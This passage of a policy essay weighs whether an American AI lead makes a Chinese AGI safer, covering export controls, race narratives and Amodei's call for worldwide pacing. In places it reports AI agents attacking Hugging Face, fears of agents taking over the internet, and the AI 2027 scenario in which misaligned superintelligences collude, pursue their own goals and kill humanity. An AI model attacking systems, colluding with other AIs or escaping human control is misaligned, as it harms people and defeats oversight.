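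There is also evidence that the companies would like to be more careful. Within days of Coxon's resignation, Amodei, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Elon Musk all called for slower development. *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026) reports that nearly 1,400 employees of frontier AI companies had signed a statement asking for the tools to slow development. Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, whether or not other companies did the same. But in November it released Fable 5.2, which scored 14 points higher on Epoch's index than its June model. Amodei's plan allows this because he wants slower progress, not a halt. Still, outsiders have little evidence so far that Anthropic has slowed down.

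The US government is a larger obstacle. The day after Amodei published his essay, President Trump played down calls for his administration to slow AI development and said that "whoever wins AI, wins" (Castillo and Chan, 2026, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*). A few days later, he called the fear of extinction a "hoax".

His refusal matters because no single company owns the American lead. OpenAI may be nine months ahead of DeepSeek, but if it spent three of those months on safety, it could fall behind Anthropic. American companies would have to slow down together, and Leicht warns that if one major developer refused, almost as much risk could remain as before. Competition law might also stop the companies from agreeing to this without the government's help.

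Supporters of an American lead can reply that people will become more careful as the danger becomes more obvious. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents was one of Amodei's two main reasons for changing his mind. But that attack was fairly harmless, and the next warning might be much worse or come too late. The United States currently has a lead and a president who does not want to use it for safety.

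### What the United States could do about China's AGI

Even if an American company built an aligned AGI first, a Chinese company could build a misaligned one. Aschenbrenner expects the United States to prevent this by offering China a deal China is too weak to refuse. Rendall and colleagues object that he seems to assume China would not attack before the Americans finished. He also seems to assume that the United States could then either intimidate the Chinese government or disarm and overthrow it without unacceptable consequences.

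An American lead would probably have to be very large to make a misaligned Chinese AGI less likely. On a numbered scale of AI capability imagined by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, a country at level 30 might dominate one at level 15, but not one at level 29. China could also steal the American model. On a five-level scale of computer security, the best AI companies are thought to be at level two or three, and only the top level would keep out the most capable governments.

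If American companies use up a nine-month lead on safety work while China keeps going, they can't also use that lead to force a deal.

Aschenbrenner answers that once AI starts improving itself, even a lead of a few months could become decisive, so the Americans could spend part of it and still be far ahead. But they would have to let AI improve itself very quickly, when they would understand it least. *Against racing to AGI* points out that this would make it more likely that no human controlled the leading AI. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) similarly asks Amodei why we should assume that the United States will still control AI if it becomes powerful enough to outweigh factories, energy and alliances.

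A more promising version of the argument doesn't rely on threats. No country benefits if its rival loses control of a superintelligence, so an American company that learned to align one would have a reason to tell everyone how. As a Cold War precedent, Rendall and colleagues mention that the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, which prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. For sharing to work, the American lead would only have to be long enough for Chinese companies to adopt the method before they built an AGI.

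The best reason to think an American lead could make a Chinese AGI safer is probably that the US could develop safety methods first and share them with China. But a method that makes models more reliable could also make them more useful, so Washington might keep it secret. If Washington did share it, Chinese engineers might suspect a trick. The US could also share safety research without trying to hold China back, and China might then be more willing to trust it.

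### Export controls

Export controls are the main American policy for keeping the lead. Chhabra (2025) argued for tighter controls on Anthropic's behalf at a Senate hearing, calling access to chips and chipmaking tools the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. In May 2026, Anthropic argued that democracies already have a substantial lead in computing power and mainly need to avoid squandering it.

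There is good evidence that the controls delay Chinese AI. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, complained to his investors about a lack of resources. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment* cites an estimate that Huawei's chips will provide 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027.

When DeepSeek became famous in early 2025, some people concluded that the controls had failed. Amodei told ChinaTalk that Anthropic had thought for over a year that DeepSeek was probably the most capable Chinese developer. He had also written that its releases made the controls more important. Both positions make some sense, because the controls did not stop DeepSeek from building a good model but could still stop China from training and running AI on the American scale.

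However, a delay doesn't make a Chinese AGI safer unless somebody uses the time well, and the controls might even make it less safe.

A company short of chips might do less safety testing. If DeepSeek has 20,000 chips and spends 5 per cent of their time on safety, it has the equivalent of 1,000 chips for that work. An American company with 20 times as many chips would have the equivalent of 20,000 if it spent the same share. Managers at the company with fewer chips might also cut safety tests before they cut training.

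A chip shortage caused by export controls could plausibly be limiting safety work at Chinese labs, but the evidence is weak. These controls do not restrict xAI or France's Mistral, yet both scored below Zhipu and Alibaba in the summer 2026 safety index. Many of the index's criteria, such as a written safety framework or a whistleblower policy, require no chips. Testing a finished model also takes far less computing power than training one, and Huawei's chips are fairly good at running finished models. The shortage probably does more harm to research that involves retraining a model many times, such as experiments on how hidden goals arise.

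Another worry is that the controls make China more determined. Xi has called for hardware and software free of foreign dependence, and Beijing has discouraged companies from buying some Nvidia chips even when Washington would allow the sale. But China was trying to build its own chip industry well before the United States imposed broad controls in 2022. The controls have probably strengthened that policy, but there is much less evidence that they have made Chinese leaders want AGI sooner or care less about safety.

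The controls also give companies a reason to hide what they are doing. Chinese companies have obtained computing power through smuggled chips and data centres abroad, and a company that uses smuggled chips can't be open about where it trains its models. This could become a serious problem if China and the United States agreed to limit large training runs, because inspectors would need to know where the chips were, and smuggled ones would be the hardest to find.

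Paul Triolo, in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, traces the American chip controls partly to "compute governance", the idea that governments can regulate AI by controlling access to chips. Controls that lead owners to hide their chips make this harder. But the controls have not made Chinese AI secretive in general, since Moonshot and DeepSeek still publish their models' weights.

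Export controls probably make a Chinese AGI less likely in the next few years, but there is little sign that they would make it better aligned. The United States has also repeatedly loosened the controls, for example by allowing sales of Nvidia's H200 under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues take this as a sign that Washington is not always racing.

### A follower that speeds up with the leader

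Faster American progress may not lengthen the lead if Chinese companies learn from American models. Suppose that, without a race, an American company would build AGI in early 2030 and a Chinese one nine months later. If the American company raced and finished in early 2028, a Chinese company that depended completely on copying it would also finish two years earlier. The lead would still be nine months, and both countries would have two fewer years for safety work. If the Chinese company learned nothing from the American one, the lead would grow to two years and nine months.

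American progress gives Chinese companies some help, because they can distil American models and learn which methods have already worked. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that more chips and data may bring smaller and smaller gains, which would make it easier to catch up than to advance the frontier. The AISI found that the gap in hacking ability had broadly held since July even though the best models were improving quickly, as one would expect if the two sides sped up together. This doesn't prove that copying was the cause, because Chinese engineers also have better AI tools of their own than they had a year ago.

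American companies could weaken this link by keeping their best models private, but they would lose sales and the public would know less about what they had built.

If Chinese progress depends heavily on American progress, the United States would lose less by slowing down than it seems. Chinese companies would keep improving until they reached the American level, but after that they would have to make new advances themselves, which is slower. An American slowdown could therefore delay a Chinese AGI too, even without an agreement.

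### Whether the race is an American story

The argument for an American lead assumes that China would be racing whatever the United States did. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh finds that neither Chinese rhetoric nor public evidence about investment supports the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence, which he considers almost entirely American.

Some people who tell this story stand to benefit from it. OpenAI has argued against certain AI regulations on the grounds that they would hurt America's chances against China, and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg wrote in August 2026 in favour of actions that speed up American innovation and "slow geopolitical rivals". Rendall and colleagues compare this to past cases in which groups with inside knowledge exaggerated foreign threats because they would gain from a tougher policy.

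The belief that China is racing to build AGI could become self-fulfilling. If American officials hold it, they may relax safety rules so that their own companies can go faster. Seeing this, Chinese leaders might conclude that they had to hurry too, which would give American officials the evidence they had lacked. Political scientists call this kind of spiral a security dilemma, because each side's attempt to protect itself looks like a threat to the other. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* criticises Amodei for leaving it out of his account of China.

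Ó hÉigeartaigh is more convincing about the Chinese government than about Chinese companies. China's official plans and its refusal of some American chips fit his account, but DeepSeek and Alibaba have openly said that their goal is AGI or superintelligence. According to Thorbecke, the researcher Zilan Qian argues that many people in the West underestimate how far Chinese work on self-improving AI has progressed, partly because Chinese researchers use different terms for it.

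Some of the evidence that there was no race is also out of date. In 2025, *Against racing to AGI* cited the movement of researchers between countries as a sign that nobody was really racing. Since then, China has restricted its AI researchers' travel, told some start-ups not to take American money without clearance, and drafted export controls on its own AI technology. These steps show that China increasingly treats AI as a strategic asset, though not that it is racing to AGI. Talk of a race could also have been self-fulfilling, since most of these steps came after years of such talk and of American controls.

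In 2024 the race was probably mostly an American idea, but that is less true now. It is very hard to tell how far American policy caused the change, because China had its own reasons to protect a successful industry.

### The Chinese AI in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and several co-authors published in April 2025, describes how such a race might go. In it, the fictional American company OpenBrain is ahead of its Chinese rival, DeepCent. China steals one of OpenBrain's models and stays only a couple of months behind. OpenBrain's researchers then find signs that their newest AI is misaligned, and the story splits into two endings.

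In the "race" ending, OpenBrain continues development because China is so close behind. Both countries end up with misaligned superintelligences. The two AIs arrange a peace treaty and design a joint successor that is supposed to enforce it but serves their own goals. The successor later kills humanity with biological weapons.

In the "slowdown" ending, the United States pools its companies' computing power, brings in outside researchers, and replaces the suspect AI with one that people understand better. This leads to an aligned American superintelligence. The Chinese one is still misaligned, but it is weaker, so the Americans can bargain with it. They give it some resources in distant space in return for its cooperation.

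AI 2027 shows what its writers found plausible and is not evidence about what China would do. They chose to make the Chinese AI misaligned in both endings, and another writer could have had DeepCent's engineers find the problem. But the story usefully illustrates the best case for an American lead. The Americans are far enough ahead to slow down, they do so, and they can still dictate terms afterwards. Even then, their lead only makes the Chinese AI possible to contain and does nothing to align it. The Party loses power in both endings despite its wish to stay in control.

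### The call for worldwide pacing

On 12 September 2026, Amodei called for the whole world to slow the development of frontier AI, a policy he calls pacing. His reasons were that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its own successors, and that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He worried that in six to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet.

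His plan has three steps, though not necessarily in strict order. Each company would give independent evaluators constant access to its models and training. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as this was possible and they could verify compliance. He also called for the United States to keep restricting chip sales to China, and warned that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger to the world.

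Two days later, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun replied that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper the governance of AI, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026). Lian Jye Su, of the research firm Omdia, told The Guardian that China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause on American companies' terms.

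China's reply is some evidence that foreign competition would make its leaders accept the risk, because they treated a warning about loss of control as a move in the competition. But it wasn't a fair test. Amodei runs a company and could not offer China anything on behalf of the United States, whose president had already played down the idea. He was also asking China to slow down while it was behind and to stay behind. Even a Chinese leader who was terrified of a misaligned AGI could reasonably have rejected that proposal.

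China had not rejected the concern itself. On the same day that Guo spoke, TC260 warned in its new safety framework that AI's self-improvement might outrun people's ability to control it. The News International reports that the researcher Gabriel Wagner sees more common ground between Amodei and the Chinese government than people might assume. Singer thinks Beijing's position reflects its rivalry with Washington and may well change as Chinese companies see evidence of catastrophic risk in their own models.

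Others doubt that China will agree to a deal without pressure. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, agrees that China will never accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. He thinks the United States must be ready to use "the threat of throttling" to encourage a mutual one. Smith thinks China first has to become properly scared of AI. Salib's threat could make that less likely, because Chinese officials already suspect that American warnings about AI are a way to hold their country back.

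Amodei's position may be better evidence about the effect of competition than Beijing's reply. He believes AI could do catastrophic damage within a year, but he still won't stop building it while others carry on, and he wants to keep his country's lead. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists the proposals for legislation in a second essay on pacing, which Amodei had published by December. They include a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development. Amodei wants a law partly because a company that slows down alone may lose its place to a competitor. If someone this worried feels unable to stop alone, China's leaders could easily feel the same about the United States.

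China's leaders do have one advantage over him, because they could order all of their country's companies to slow down at once. But they would want to know that the Americans were slowing down too, and Singer says the science of checking this is still at an early stage.
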